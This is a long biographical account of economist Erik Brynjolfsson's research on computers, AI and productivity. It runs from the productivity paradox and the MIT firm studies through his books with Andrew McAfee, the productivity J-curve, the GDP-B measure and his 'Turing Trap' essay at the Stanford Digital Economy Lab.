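# The career of Erik Brynjolfsson, from MIT Sloan to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab

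## Harvard, the MIT doctorate and the early research on computers and productivity, 1984 to 2010

Erik Brynjolfsson is an American economist who studies how computers, and now artificial intelligence, affect productivity, firms and work. He taught at the MIT Sloan School of Management from 1990 to 2020 and now directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. For some thirty-five years he has studied why a technology that plainly impresses its users can take so long to make an economy more productive, and what firms have to change before it does. His work matters to the debate on AI because AI has raised the same question again.

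### From expert systems to economics

Brynjolfsson earned two degrees at Harvard in 1984, an AB in applied mathematics and an SM in applied mathematics and decision science, according to his Stanford GSB faculty profile, *Erik Brynjolfsson*. He and his college roommate, Tod Loofbourrow, then taught two courses at Harvard Extension School, one on building expert systems and one on applications of AI. They also started a company to build expert systems, which they named Foundation Technologies after the Isaac Asimov novels in which mathematical social scientists save a galactic civilization.

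An expert system was a program that applied a specialist's knowledge in the form of if-then rules. Brynjolfsson described building them in a March 2025 conversation with the economist Paul Krugman, *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* He would sit down with experts in banking and other fields, draw out rules (if someone is coughing, they might have a cold) and code each one by hand. The program could apply only the rules people had thought to give it. In machine learning, the method behind today's AI, the programmer supplies examples of inputs and outputs, and the program works out the relation between them.

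He went to MIT hoping to study AI and economics together, but he has said the combination "didn't really work out" and he had to choose. He chose economics and kept technology as his subject. He worked at MIT Sloan as a research assistant from 1986 to 1990, joined its faculty in 1990, and finished his PhD in managerial economics in 1991 with a thesis on information technology and the reorganization of work. Thomas Malone, a Sloan professor, supervised it. Another mentor was Robert Solow, the MIT economist who founded the modern theory of growth and had stated the puzzle that Brynjolfsson took up in his first major paper.

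### The productivity paradox

Productivity is output per unit of input, usually output per hour worked. Solow had shown in the 1950s that rising living standards come much more from better technology than from longer hours or more machines, so a technology as important as the computer should have raised measured productivity. But American productivity growth had slowed in the early 1970s, at about the time firms began buying computers in quantity. In 1987 Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics," and economists came to call this mismatch the productivity paradox.

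Malone and Michael Dertouzos invited Brynjolfsson to take up the subject for a study at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He searched 30 leading journals for the resulting review, *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993). The evidence was discouraging. Stephen Roach of Morgan Stanley had calculated that output per production worker rose by 16.9% between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per information worker fell by 6.6%, even though information workers were the ones receiving the computers. Using data on 60 business units, Gary Loveman estimated that computer capital added roughly nothing to output. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt found that each additional dollar spent on information technology in manufacturing brought in about 80 cents.

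Some arithmetic explains part of the puzzle. The country's stock of information technology was then worth about 10% of a year's national output. If it earned a return of 20%, it would raise output by 2%, or about 0.06% a year over the 30 or so years firms had taken to build it up. That is too small to detect among everything else that affects an economy. Brynjolfsson calculated that the true return could be anywhere from minus 20% to plus 40% without changing annual growth by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. The national figures of the 1980s were therefore almost no evidence of whether computers raised productivity, and researchers had to rely mainly on studies of firms and industries.

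Brynjolfsson considered four explanations for the apparent lack of productivity gains from computers: mismeasurement, time lags, redistribution between firms, and mismanagement. The first two meant that computers might be producing large benefits that researchers had missed, while the last two meant that there was no large benefit to find.

The case for mismeasurement starts with managers' reasons for buying computers, which often include better quality, variety, speed and service. Statisticians measure these poorly. A clothing maker that offers more colors and sizes gives its customers something they value but loses economies of scale, so its measured productivity will typically be lower than that of a firm making one shirt in one color. Cash machines can even lower a bank's measured productivity, because customers who use them write fewer checks. When Martin Baily and Robert Gordon revised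 the official methods for finance, insurance and real estate, their corrections added 2.3% a year to that sector's productivity between 1973 and 1987. Inputs are mismeasured too. Firms charge software and training to the year they pay for them, though both yield benefits for years, so the costs outpace the gains as long as spending keeps rising.

Measurement error could produce an apparent slowdown, however, only if it had become worse, as Brynjolfsson acknowledged. If statisticians had understated output by the same proportion before computers arrived, their growth figures would still be right. He also reported that skeptics complained that service had deteriorated by many measures and doubted the value of six dozen brands of breakfast cereal.

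Brynjolfsson had some evidence of his own for time lags. He, Malone and others had found that the strongest effects of computers on the organization of firms took two to three years to appear. Many executives expected to wait as long as five years for a return. Redistribution meant that a firm might use computers to win customers from its rivals, or to learn of a price change before they did, and profit without adding to total output. That could explain weak national figures but not Loveman's result, because under redistribution the firms that spend heavily on computers should look unusually productive. Mismanagement meant that managers might buy computers out of habit or for their own convenience, and add them to procedures that no longer made sense. Someone who had learned in 1960 to gather all the available information before deciding would, with a computer, collect more than they could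 handle.

Brynjolfsson thought mismeasurement might account for "the lion's share" of the gap between expectation and performance. He has since changed his mind, telling Krugman that it is perhaps not even the biggest part of the explanation. He credited the economist Chad Syverson with the argument that statisticians also mismeasured earlier inventions. He now stresses the time businesses need to reorganize.

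### Electric motors and missing capital

The classic case of slow reorganization comes from the economic historian Paul David, who studied the electrification of factories. Owners began to install electric motors in the 1880s. At first they took out the steam engine and put one large motor where it had stood, and little else changed: the machines still had to sit close to the shafts and rods that carried the power. But electric motors come in all sizes. Each machine could have its own, and then engineers could set out the factory according to the flow of materials. It took about a generation of managers to see this. As Brynjolfsson tells it, with a warning that he is oversimplifying, the big gains came 30 or 40 years after the first motors, and the new layouts then raised productivity by 100% or more. (In 1993 he had given the delay as twenty years, counting from the turn of the century.)

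This example illustrates several terms that recur in Brynjolfsson's work. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning it spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Steam was another, and Brynjolfsson also counts computers and AI. Redesigning the factory was a complementary investment, which is the spending on training, new procedures and reorganization needed to benefit from a new technology. This spending builds intangible capital, which consists of lasting non-physical assets such as skills and business processes. Official statistics mostly omit these assets.

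Brynjolfsson uses the computer maker Dell to show why the omission matters. Statisticians record an investment if Dell builds a second factory, but if it doubles the first factory's output through retraining and better procedures, they record no new asset, even though the company has one. He later developed this observation into the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first dips and then overshoots.

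Brynjolfsson had seen this difficulty in the 1990s, when he, Amy Renshaw and Marshall Van Alstyne studied a large maker of medical products that he calls "MacroMed." *Beyond Computation* (2000), which he wrote with Hitt, retells the case. MacroMed bought computer-controlled manufacturing equipment so that it could offer more varied products. It also abolished piece rates and gave line workers authority over the machines' schedules. The results fell well short of what management had hoped for. Without intending any sabotage, the workers had kept their old habits, and the new machines were flexible enough to be run much like the old ones. One worker explained earnestly that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping the machine for product changeovers. This had been good advice on the old equipment, but on the new equipment it defeated the purpose, and half-finished goods piled up.

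Management finally installed the equipment at a new site with young, handpicked employees who had little to unlearn. Productivity rose so much that management ordered the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. Competitors could easily have bought similar machines, but they would still have had to work out the practices themselves, which Brynjolfsson and Hitt regard as the larger investment.

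### Evidence from firms

A single vivid case like MacroMed could not show how general the pattern was, so Brynjolfsson studied data from several hundred large American firms with Lorin Hitt, a former student of his who became a professor at the Wharton School. Their 1994 paper *Computers and Growth* covers 367 firms between 1988 and 1992, with combined sales of nearly two trillion dollars a year. They estimated that computers contributed about 1% a year to these firms' growth, more than all other capital and several times as much as research and development. They pursued the same question in *Paradox Lost?*, which Brynjolfsson remembers as showing that the paradox was beginning to reverse. Loveman's data on 60 business units dated from the early 1980s, so the newer and larger sample may explain much of the difference from his results.

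The tool in this research is the production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to its inputs. In the simple version that Brynjolfsson and Hitt used,

q = a + β₁k + β₂l + β₃c,

where q, k, l and c are the logarithms of output, ordinary capital, labor and computer capital. The coefficient β₃ is the percentage by which output rises when computer capital rises by 1%. The term a stands for whatever the inputs leave unexplained, which economists call multifactor productivity. From β₃ it is a short step to the marginal product of computers, the value of output that an additional dollar's worth of computer services brings in. If firms own the right number of computers and the researchers have counted every cost, that figure should be one dollar. A higher figure means that firms are buying too few computers or that the researchers have left out a cost.

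In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) applied this to growth, using data on 527 large firms from 1987 to 1994. As they described the method in the paper's 2000 draft, they first took each firm's output growth and subtracted the part that growth in ordinary capital and labor would account for, weighting each input by its share of costs. They then compared the remainder with the firm's growth in computer capital, first over single years and then over progressively longer periods. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as they cost, a normal return. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times greater.

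Hardware does not usually improve with age, so something else must have been building up in the meantime. Brynjolfsson and Hitt argue that it was organizational change, which firms carry out over several years and which makes their computers worth more. On this reading, the fivefold figure includes the return on extensive retraining and redesign that the data do not record, so it does not mean that other firms had missed an easy gain. In *Beyond Computation*, they suggested that conventional figures might understate the total capital associated with computers by a factor of five or more.

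These findings do not prove that computers raise productivity, because the data record what managers chose to do and do not come from an experiment. Comparing a firm with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as one company always having been better run and having bought more computers. But firms also change. A new chief executive may improve the business and replace the computers in the same three years, and a company that is expanding for other reasons has more money for equipment. Brynjolfsson and Hitt checked one version of this problem in their earlier sample and found returns at least as high in firms that had not grown as in firms that had. Random error in the computer figures is another difficulty, since it obscures a one-year change more than a seven-year change and could by itself make the long-run estimate look larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitt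 tried several statistical methods to deal with such biases, which helps but does not remove the limits of non-experimental data.

The firm studies also don't rule out redistribution. A firm that uses computers to take sales from a rival looks more productive in these data, even though the economy may have gained nothing. Brynjolfsson and Hitt conceded that it was hard to infer benefits for the whole economy from private returns. American multifactor productivity did eventually pick up, growing by 2.7% a year between 1995 and 2000, about double the average of the previous 25 years. Brynjolfsson gives some of the credit to the internet and more to the large software systems that companies began using to run their supply chains and customer accounts. Robert Gordon, a leading scholar of economic growth, interpreted the same figures differently. He saw great gains in the industries that make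 computers but only limited evidence of gains in the industries that use them. The firm studies are fair evidence that computers helped the firms that used them, but weaker evidence of how much computers helped the national economy.

If firms need to reorganize to benefit fully from computers, then firms that buy computers should tend to reorganize as well, and firms that do both should get more from each. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested this with Timothy Bresnahan, a Stanford economist. *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002) uses American firm-level data on computers, working practices and employees' skills, including a survey of managers. They tested whether firms that have more of one of these also take on more of the others. They also used a production function to test whether the three yield more output together than they do separately.

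Both tests supported the idea. In the working-paper version, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999) describe the new way of working as broader jobs for line workers, more decentralized decisions and more self-managing teams. Firms with more computers used more of these practices, and firms with more of either tended to have more skilled workers. These findings bore on a major debate of the time about why employers' demand for skilled labor had risen so fast. Many economists blamed skill-biased technical change, meaning new technology that makes skilled workers more valuable relative to unskilled ones. Bresnahan and colleagues argued that the cause was the combination of computers, reorganization and new services, rather than computers alone. The earlier caution applies here too, perhaps with more force. Able managers may hire skilled people, trust them with decisions and buy good computers,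 in which case the three would appear together even if none made the others more productive.

### Online commerce and the MIT posts

Brynjolfsson taught at Stanford's business school as a visitor between 1996 and 1998. He recalls arguing with colleagues in the faculty lounge who thought it obvious that Barnes & Noble would crush Amazon, then a small company. His research was moving towards the internet in these years, especially towards goods that cost almost nothing to copy.

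In 1999, Brynjolfsson and Yannis Bakos showed why a seller of information goods may earn more by offering a large bundle at one price than by selling each item separately. People differ widely in what they would pay for any single item, but much less in what they would pay for the whole bundle. The seller can therefore set a price that most buyers accept, and few people go without an item that would have cost nothing to supply.

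Brynjolfsson, Yu (Jeffrey) Hu and Michael D. Smith published the bookseller study as *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy* (2003). It returned to the value of variety, a problem from the 1993 review. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a good is worth to its users and what they pay for it. An online bookseller can list far more titles than a shop can stock, so readers gain surplus from the obscure books they find there. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors estimated this gain at between $731 million and $1.03 billion for 2000. That was seven to ten times what buyers gained from the lower prices that online competition brought, which most people at the time expected to be the main benefit of shopping online. The estimate depends on how strongly buyers of obscure books respond to price, and it covers only one product. Stanford HAI's *Erik Brynjolfsson to Join Stanford Faculty* (2020)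 credits this research with the first measurement of the value of online variety, often known as the "long tail."

The sources are slightly inconsistent about his rank at MIT during the 1990s. Stanford GSB lists him as associate professor from 1990 to 1995, but he still held that title in 2000, when the author note to *Beyond Computation* also listed him as co-director of MIT's Center for eBusiness. In 2001 he became Schussel Family Professor of Management, a chair he kept until he left in 2020, and he spent 2004 and 2005 as a fellow at Harvard Business School. By 2010 he was director of the MIT Center for Digital Business, according to Markle's *Erik Brynjolfsson*. The productivity boom was over by then. Productivity growth had begun to slow in about 2005, from around 3% a year to nearer 1.4%, just as broadband and smartphones were spreading. Brynjolfsson calls this a second productivity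 paradox.

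## The collaboration with Andrew McAfee and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2011 to 2020

Through the 2010s Brynjolfsson did much of his public work with Andrew McAfee, who studies how companies use digital technology. McAfee had four degrees from MIT and a doctorate from Harvard Business School, where he also taught. His first book, *Enterprise 2.0* (2009), collected case studies of firms whose employees used new web tools to work together. At MIT he became principal research scientist of the Center for Digital Business, which Brynjolfsson directed, and the two began writing for general readers. Their collaboration combined Brynjolfsson's two decades of statistical work on computers and productivity with McAfee's detailed knowledge of how managers used new software.

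### Race Against the Machine

Brynjolfsson and McAfee self-published *Race Against the Machine* in 2011, during the slow recovery from the 2007 to 2009 recession. American output, corporate profits and spending on equipment had rebounded quickly, but unemployment remained high. They partly blamed computers, which were taking over routine information work faster than people and institutions could adjust. They wrote that workers were "losing the race against the machine, a fact reflected in today's employment statistics." The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington later quoted that line when it announced a debate on the subject.

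Apart from the employment figures, Brynjolfsson and McAfee's evidence was mostly a list of things computers had recently become able to do, such as translating languages and driving cars. They advised people to work with machines instead of competing against them. The reasoning is that a person who does the same task as a cheap program can charge little more than the program costs, while a person who does what the program cannot may become more valuable, because each hour of their work now yields more. Economists call it automation when a machine replaces a person's work and augmentation when it makes that work more productive. The book's policy proposals, which included better-paid teachers, more immigration by entrepreneurs and lower payroll taxes, were meant to move people from competing with machines to working with them.

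Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, blamed too little innovation for the previous forty years of flat American wages, which he called "the great stagnation." He and Brynjolfsson debated at the Techonomy conference in 2011, and Worth's *Erik Brynjolfsson Argues That Tech Is Major Driver of Economic Growth* gives Brynjolfsson's side. Brynjolfsson said he saw many of the same symptoms as Cowen, including a stagnant median income and fewer people at work than in 2000. But he thought technology was changing too fast for the median worker to keep up. He argued that a lack of progress could not be the problem, because productivity had grown faster in the past decade than in the 1990s.

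That comparison flattered his case, because the boom that faded in about 2005 had lifted the average for the whole decade.

### The TED debate with Robert Gordon

Robert Gordon drew on more history to argue for stagnation. He and Brynjolfsson gave opposing talks at the TED conference in February 2013. In *The death of innovation, the end of growth*, Gordon (2013) gave four reasons why American growth might slow, including debt and rising inequality. In his calculations from this period, annual growth fell from 2.0% before 2007 to 0.2%. He attributed 1.2 percentage points of the fall to "headwinds" unrelated to innovation, and the other 0.6 to a slowdown in innovation that he dated to 1972. Two thirds of the fall would therefore have remained even if Brynjolfsson had been right about technology.

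Prospect's *Is technology set to steal your job?* (2014) sets out Gordon's comparison of computers with earlier inventions. The light bulb, a reliable internal combustion engine and the first wireless signal all arrived in 1879, and together they transformed homes, transport and offices. American productivity grew by 2.36% a year from 1891 to 1972, but by only 1.59% from 1972 to 2012, apart from one burst in the 1990s. Gordon thought driverless cars were minor compared with the invention of the car.

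In *The key to growth?*, Brynjolfsson (2013) replied that electrified factories had also taken 30 years to become more productive. He gave three reasons to expect another acceleration. Digital goods can be copied perfectly at almost no cost. Computers improve exponentially, so that a child's PlayStation was more powerful than a military supercomputer from 1996. Inventions can also be combined. One of his students had built an app in a few weeks that reached 1.3 million users. He could do this because he built it on Facebook, which was built on the web, which was built on the internet. On this view, each new idea adds to the stock from which people make the next, whereas Cowen and Gordon worried that the easy ideas had run out.

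Some of his other points were weaker. He said productivity was at an all-time high, but in a growing economy almost every year sets a record, whether growth is fast or slow. He also estimated that official figures missed more than $300 billion a year in free online goods and services, roughly 2% of American output, which was then about $16 trillion. Even if all of that value had appeared within ten years, counting it would have added only about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

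When Brynjolfsson and Gordon later shared a panel at the Cato Institute, a questioner whose remarks appear in Equitable Growth's *Cato Institute Conference* pointed out that they might be measuring different things. Economists usually ask how fast the cost of today's marketed goods is falling. Brynjolfsson seemed to be asking how fast the cost of being equally well off was falling, which free goods can lower a great deal. This explains some of the disagreement, but not their different forecasts for ordinary productivity. In *Prospects for Growth in the Second Machine Age*, his slides for a 2015 talk at the Philadelphia Fed, Brynjolfsson answered the stagnation forecast by citing a similar one that Alvin Hansen had made in the late 1930s, shortly before decades of rapid growth. The comparison is a fair warning against confident pessimism, but it isn't evidence that growth was about to recover.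 Productivity growth stayed low for the rest of the decade, as Gordon had expected, and the two later made a bet on the 2020s.

### Bounty and spread

*The Second Machine Age*, which Norton published in January 2014, is broader than *Race Against the Machine*. The earlier book dealt with one weak recovery, while this one describes a long transition in which computers do for mental work what the steam engine did for physical work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had ridden in Google's driverless car and seen Watson, the IBM system that beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* They had also seen Baxter, a factory robot that a worker could train by moving its arms. Robots had long been worse at simple physical tasks than at advanced calculation, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee took Baxter as a sign that this was changing.

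Brynjolfsson and McAfee called the gains from technology the "bounty" and the unequal distribution of those gains the "spread." Total wealth can grow while most people get no richer, because no economic law requires everyone to share in the growth. They attributed the spread to three effects of new technology: it raises the pay of skilled workers relative to others, raises the income of owners relative to employees, and lets the best performers in a market take most of the sales.

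The TurboTax example from the TED talk shows all three. The $39 program gave millions of Americans faster and cheaper tax returns, which is the bounty. Brynjolfsson reported that 17% of tax preparers no longer had jobs. People who could write such software were in demand, and the founders of the company that owned it did very well. Since another copy costs almost nothing to supply, one good program can serve most of the country.

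Brynjolfsson's favorite example of augmentation was freestyle chess, in which people may use computers. Garry Kasparov organized a tournament whose winners had neither a grandmaster nor a supercomputer but worked well together and with their machines. Brynjolfsson concluded that such a team could beat any computer or any person playing alone. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little, so the example now also shows that augmentation may not last. Even at the time, Brynjolfsson (2014) said in *What does the second machine age mean for our jobs?* that it was unclear whether people would complement the new machines or be crowded out by them.

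McAfee defended the employment argument in a September 2013 debate with Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *ITIF Debate* (2013), McAfee said output and productivity were still growing while wages and jobs tapered off, a split he and Brynjolfsson called the "great decoupling." He blamed globalization, outsourcing and tax policy as well as technology. Atkinson thought the decoupling misleading because women's entry into the workforce had raised the earlier employment figures and a growing number of retirees was now holding them down. He also argued that automation lowers prices, which leaves customers with money to spend elsewhere and creates other jobs. He thought the loss of manufacturing to other countries better explained American unemployment.

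Prospect added that robots do not set tax rates, deregulate finance or decide how governments respond to a recession. The magazine accepted much of the book's diagnosis but called its remedies, such as better schools and support for start-ups, "tiny and naive" compared with the change the book predicted.

The critics were largely right about the number of jobs. American unemployment fell to about 3.5% by the end of 2019 while computers kept improving, which suggests that weak demand after the recession had much to do with the earlier joblessness. The argument that technology increases inequality does not depend on unemployment and held up better, though it is hard to say how much of the inequality came from technology rather than policy and trade.

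In *Machine, Platform, Crowd* (2017), Brynjolfsson and McAfee turned from technology's effects on the economy to how companies should respond. They argued that managers should rely somewhat less on human judgment, products and in-house experts, and more on machines, platforms and outside crowds. To support the greater use of machines, they cited studies in which statistical formulas matched or beat expert judgment, and the program AlphaGo's victory over a champion at Go. Their examples of platforms were Uber and Airbnb, which sold rides and rooms that other people supplied. To illustrate the use of crowds, they described how General Electric's appliance business developed an ice maker with the help of outside designers and advance orders from the public. These examples are mostly successes, so they explain the options better than they show how often a typical firm would benefit.

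### The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy

The books' concerns became a research program in 2013. Wladawsky-Berger (2013) reported in February that the Center for Digital Business had just launched an initiative on how digital technology affects business, the economy and society, with Brynjolfsson and McAfee as its leaders. MIT Sloan presented it publicly that July with four subjects: the future of work, big data, new business models and networks. (The initiative's later annual report dates its founding to 2014.)

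The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy had grown to more than 45 research projects by 2016, and it held 16 events for 2,215 people that year, according to its *2016 Year in Review* (2017). Students in its Analytics Lab worked on data problems that companies supplied. Brynjolfsson was director and McAfee co-director, and Robert Solow sat on the advisory board with Eric Schmidt of Alphabet and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn. Accenture was the founding corporate member. Amazon and Microsoft were also paying members, and the Ford and Rockefeller foundations and Google.org gave money. Much of the funding therefore came from companies with an interest in how the public judged their technology.

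The initiative also tried to narrow the spread through its Inclusive Innovation Challenge, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee co-founded. The challenge gave prizes to organizations that used technology to widen economic opportunity. The first round, in 2016, drew 243 applicants from 35 countries, and 24 winners shared $1 million. Laboratoria and Year Up each won a grand prize. In *IIC Awards $1 Million to Global Innovation Leaders*, Winn (2019) reports that the prizes totaled $1.6 million by the fourth round in 2019. JobGet, a mobile service that matched low-income job seekers with employers, was one of that round's four grand-prize winners.

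When Brynjolfsson left for Stanford, Sinan Aral, a scholar of social media and his former doctoral student, succeeded him on July 1, 2020. MIT Sloan (2020) announced that McAfee would stay as co-director. By 2025 the initiative had seven research groups, and Aral led the one on generative AI and decentralization.

### Which tasks suit machine learning

Meanwhile, Brynjolfsson was returning in his own research to AI, which he had put aside as a graduate student. In 2017 he co-chaired a National Academies committee on automation and the American workforce with Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. That December the two published "What can machine learning do? Workforce implications" in *Science*. Because a job usually contains many tasks, they examined which tasks a machine could learn from examples, whereas forecasts of the time often gave whole occupations a probability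 of automation.

They gave eight conditions for a task to suit machine learning. The task should turn well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, as when a program reads a medical image and labels it. Large sets of examples should exist or be possible to create, and there should be clear feedback on whether an answer is good. The task should not need long chains of reasoning that draw on common sense. Nobody should need a detailed explanation of the answer, and users should be able to tolerate some errors. The relation to be learned should not change quickly, and the work should not require physical dexterity or mobility. Language models have since made the condition about reasoning, in particular, out of date, so the list describes the machine learning of 2017 better than it describes the limits of AI today.

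The paper's economics is less dated. Whether automating a task reduces employment depends partly on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose software lets each worker serve twice as many customers and the price falls by half. If customers then buy three times as much, the firm needs 50 percent more workers. If they buy only a little more, it needs fewer than before. Atkinson's point about lower prices is therefore one of several possibilities, and the outcome may differ between occupations.

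### AI and the productivity J-curve

Productivity was growing slowly, which was odd if machine learning suited so many tasks. In 2013 Brynjolfsson had told his TED audience that productivity was doing all right. By 2017 he accepted that it had slowed and tried to explain why in "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox," a paper with Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago and Daniel Rock, then a doctoral student at MIT. The slowdown was not limited to America. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, found one after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In the 2017 paper, the three economists weighed three explanations from Brynjolfsson's 1993 review (mismeasurement, redistribution and time lags) and a new one, that the hopes for AI were false. They thought time lags were the most important.

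*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) then showed how a delay could distort the statistics. Suppose a firm makes 100 units of goods with 100 hours of labor. It adopts a new technology and moves 10 of those hours to retraining and redesign, so output falls to 90. Later all 100 hours go back to production, and with the new procedures the firm makes 115 units.

| | Before | During the change | Afterwards |
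|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Hours spent reorganizing | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Measured output per hour | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Efficiency with intangible capital counted | 1.00 | 1.00 | about 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%, from 0.90 to 1.15. The fall is an illusion because the firm also produced intangible capital during the change. If that capital is worth what it cost, about 10 units, total output was still 100.

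Later, the firm does make 115 units in 100 hours, so its output per hour is 15% higher than at the start. But part of that gain is the return on the earlier investment, just as if the firm had bought a machine, so efficiency rose by less than 15%. If a year's use of the new procedures is worth, say, 5 units, the firm used 105 units of inputs to make 115 of output, and its efficiency rose by about 9.5%. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, and a graph of the error looks like a J.

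For growth rates in the whole economy, the error from one kind of capital is

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (gᵢ − gₖ),

where growth means growth in multifactor productivity. Here m is the value of all the capital that comes with each dollar of counted investment, s is counted investment as a share of output, and gᵢ and gₖ are the growth rates of investment and of the capital stock. Take m = 3 and s = 2%. If investment grows by 20% a year and the stock by 10%, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.4 points. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock still grows by 10%, they overstate it by 0.2 points. When the two rates meet, the error disappears, even though firms still own the hidden capital.

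Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated m from the stock market because it can't be observed directly. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the excess may reflect intangible capital. In their data, a dollar of research and development capital was associated with roughly two to three dollars of market value. But investors will also pay more for a firm if it faces little competition or if they are too optimistic, and either would inflate the estimate of intangible capital.

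The authors then asked whether AI could already explain the slowdown. American growth had fallen from 2.72% a year in 2000 to 2007 to 2.17% in 2010 to 2017. In a $19.5 trillion economy, the difference of 0.55 percentage points was about $107 billion a year. Companies were investing $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016, so to explain the slowdown, each dollar would have had to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted investment. They found this plausible for 2017, but AI spending had been far smaller a few years earlier, so AI could not explain much of the slowdown before then.

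Intangibles tied to older technology, computer hardware and software, mattered more. After adjusting for them, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) put multifactor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The adjustment can explain only a modest part of the productivity slowdown, however, because it also raises the level reached during the preceding boom. The gap was already 11.3% at the end of 2004, according to the revised working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. It widened by only about 0.3 points a year during the slowdown, while annual growth in output per hour had fallen by around 1.5 points.

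The J-curve convincingly explains how statistics can mislead. It is harder to use as a forecast, because a firm that invests 10 hours well looks the same, until its output rises, as one that wastes them on a failed reorganization.

### After 2020

Since Brynjolfsson moved to Stanford, he and McAfee have mostly written separately. In 2023 McAfee published *The Geek Way*, about the management culture of technology companies, and he remains co-director of the MIT initiative. Brynjolfsson developed the theme of their first book, *Race Against the Machine*, in his essay on the "Turing Trap," the danger of building AI to imitate people. He traced the idea back to the book in a conversation published by Brookings (2022).

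Brynjolfsson and McAfee have kept working together. In 2023, they and Rock wrote an article for *Harvard Business Review* on how companies can use generative AI. They also co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses decide where to use AI by examining their work task by task, a method that grew out of Brynjolfsson's research with Mitchell and Rock. The company gives both men a financial interest in the reorganization they recommend. Brynjolfsson told Krugman that he spends more and more time showing managers how to use AI productively, partly to improve his odds of winning the bet with Gordon.

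## The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and its research since 2020

Stanford announced in February 2020 that Brynjolfsson would join its faculty that July. He told Stanford HAI that the chance to lead a new research group, the Digital Economy Lab, was "a huge part of what attracted me." He had been flying to Silicon Valley more and more often to meet the people whose technology he studied, and he had already written papers with several Stanford economists.

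The lab opened in July 2020 as part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Its executive director, Christie Ko, had been associate director of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. According to The Stanford Daily's *Digital Economy Lab to join Stanford HAI Institute* (2020), the lab initially planned to study how robots and automation affect jobs, the value of free digital services, and the technologies behind remote work.

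The lab still belongs to HAI, and the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) co-sponsors it. Its publications cover AI agents, digital platforms, new economic measures and transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change growth, work and incomes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In December 2025 it released 21 essays on transformative AI as the second volume of *The Digitalist Papers*, a series that HAI and the Project Liberty Institute support. In November 2026 the lab held a hackathon where about 40 people worked alongside their AI agents, and a meeting on authorship with the publisher Holtzbrinck.

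Individuals and organizations fund the lab through Stanford. One funder is ADP, the largest American payroll provider, which also supplies the data for the lab's best-known study. Six people at the lab, including Brynjolfsson and a pre-doctoral fellow, work on the dashboard that grew out of that study.

### What free goods are worth

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what people pay, so a free service counts toward it mainly through advertising. GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, is an attempt to add the consumer surplus that GDP leaves out.

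Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers measured the value of a free good by offering people money to go without it. In 2016 and 2017, they asked nearly 3,000 American Facebook users to choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a single stated sum. The sum varied among users, so the share who accepted each amount traced out a demand curve. The researchers enforced the choice for about one participant in 200, picked at random, to give everyone a reason to answer truthfully. Half the users would give up Facebook for a month for about $48 in 2016, and for about $38 in 2017. At the 2016 figure, Facebook was worth about $580 a year to the typical user.

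In October 2025, Brynjolfsson, Collis, Erwin Diewert, Eggers and Kevin Fox published the GDP-B paper, which converts such valuations into growth rates. They calculated that counting Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. That is a lot for one product, but it would take between 14 and 30 Facebooks to make up for the productivity slowdown that began in the mid-2000s. Someone may refuse to leave Facebook mainly because their friends are on it. In that case, the experiment measures what that person would lose by leaving while their friends stayed, not what everyone would lose if Facebook closed.

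Generative AI is another product that many people use without paying. Stanford's annual AI Index estimated that it was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier (Manila Times, 2026).

### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine was intelligent by seeing if people could tell its answers from a human's. Many AI researchers have tried to build machines that match human abilities ever since. In his essay *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that focusing too much on this goal harms workers and wastes much of what AI could do.

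The argument builds on the distinction between automation and augmentation in *Race Against the Machine*. A machine built to imitate people can replace them and hold down their pay, while one that extends their abilities can raise it. For example, a person with a bulldozer earns more than a person with a shovel. Because median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, Brynjolfsson infers that augmentation has mattered more than automation for most of that time.

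Bargaining power depends on the same difference. Employees used to carry most of the knowledge a business needs in their heads, where no employer could own it, and this gave them a say in decisions as well as a wage. Once that knowledge is in software, the software's owner can copy, sell and concentrate it. The output of a fully automated economy could still be shared widely, but people whose work nobody needed would depend on payments from those who controlled the machines, and would be in a poor position to object if the payments stopped. Because wealth also brings political influence, they might never be able to change the arrangement, which is why Brynjolfsson calls it a trap. He cites free trade as a warning. Economists had proposed compensating the workers who lost from it, but in his account the winners reneged.

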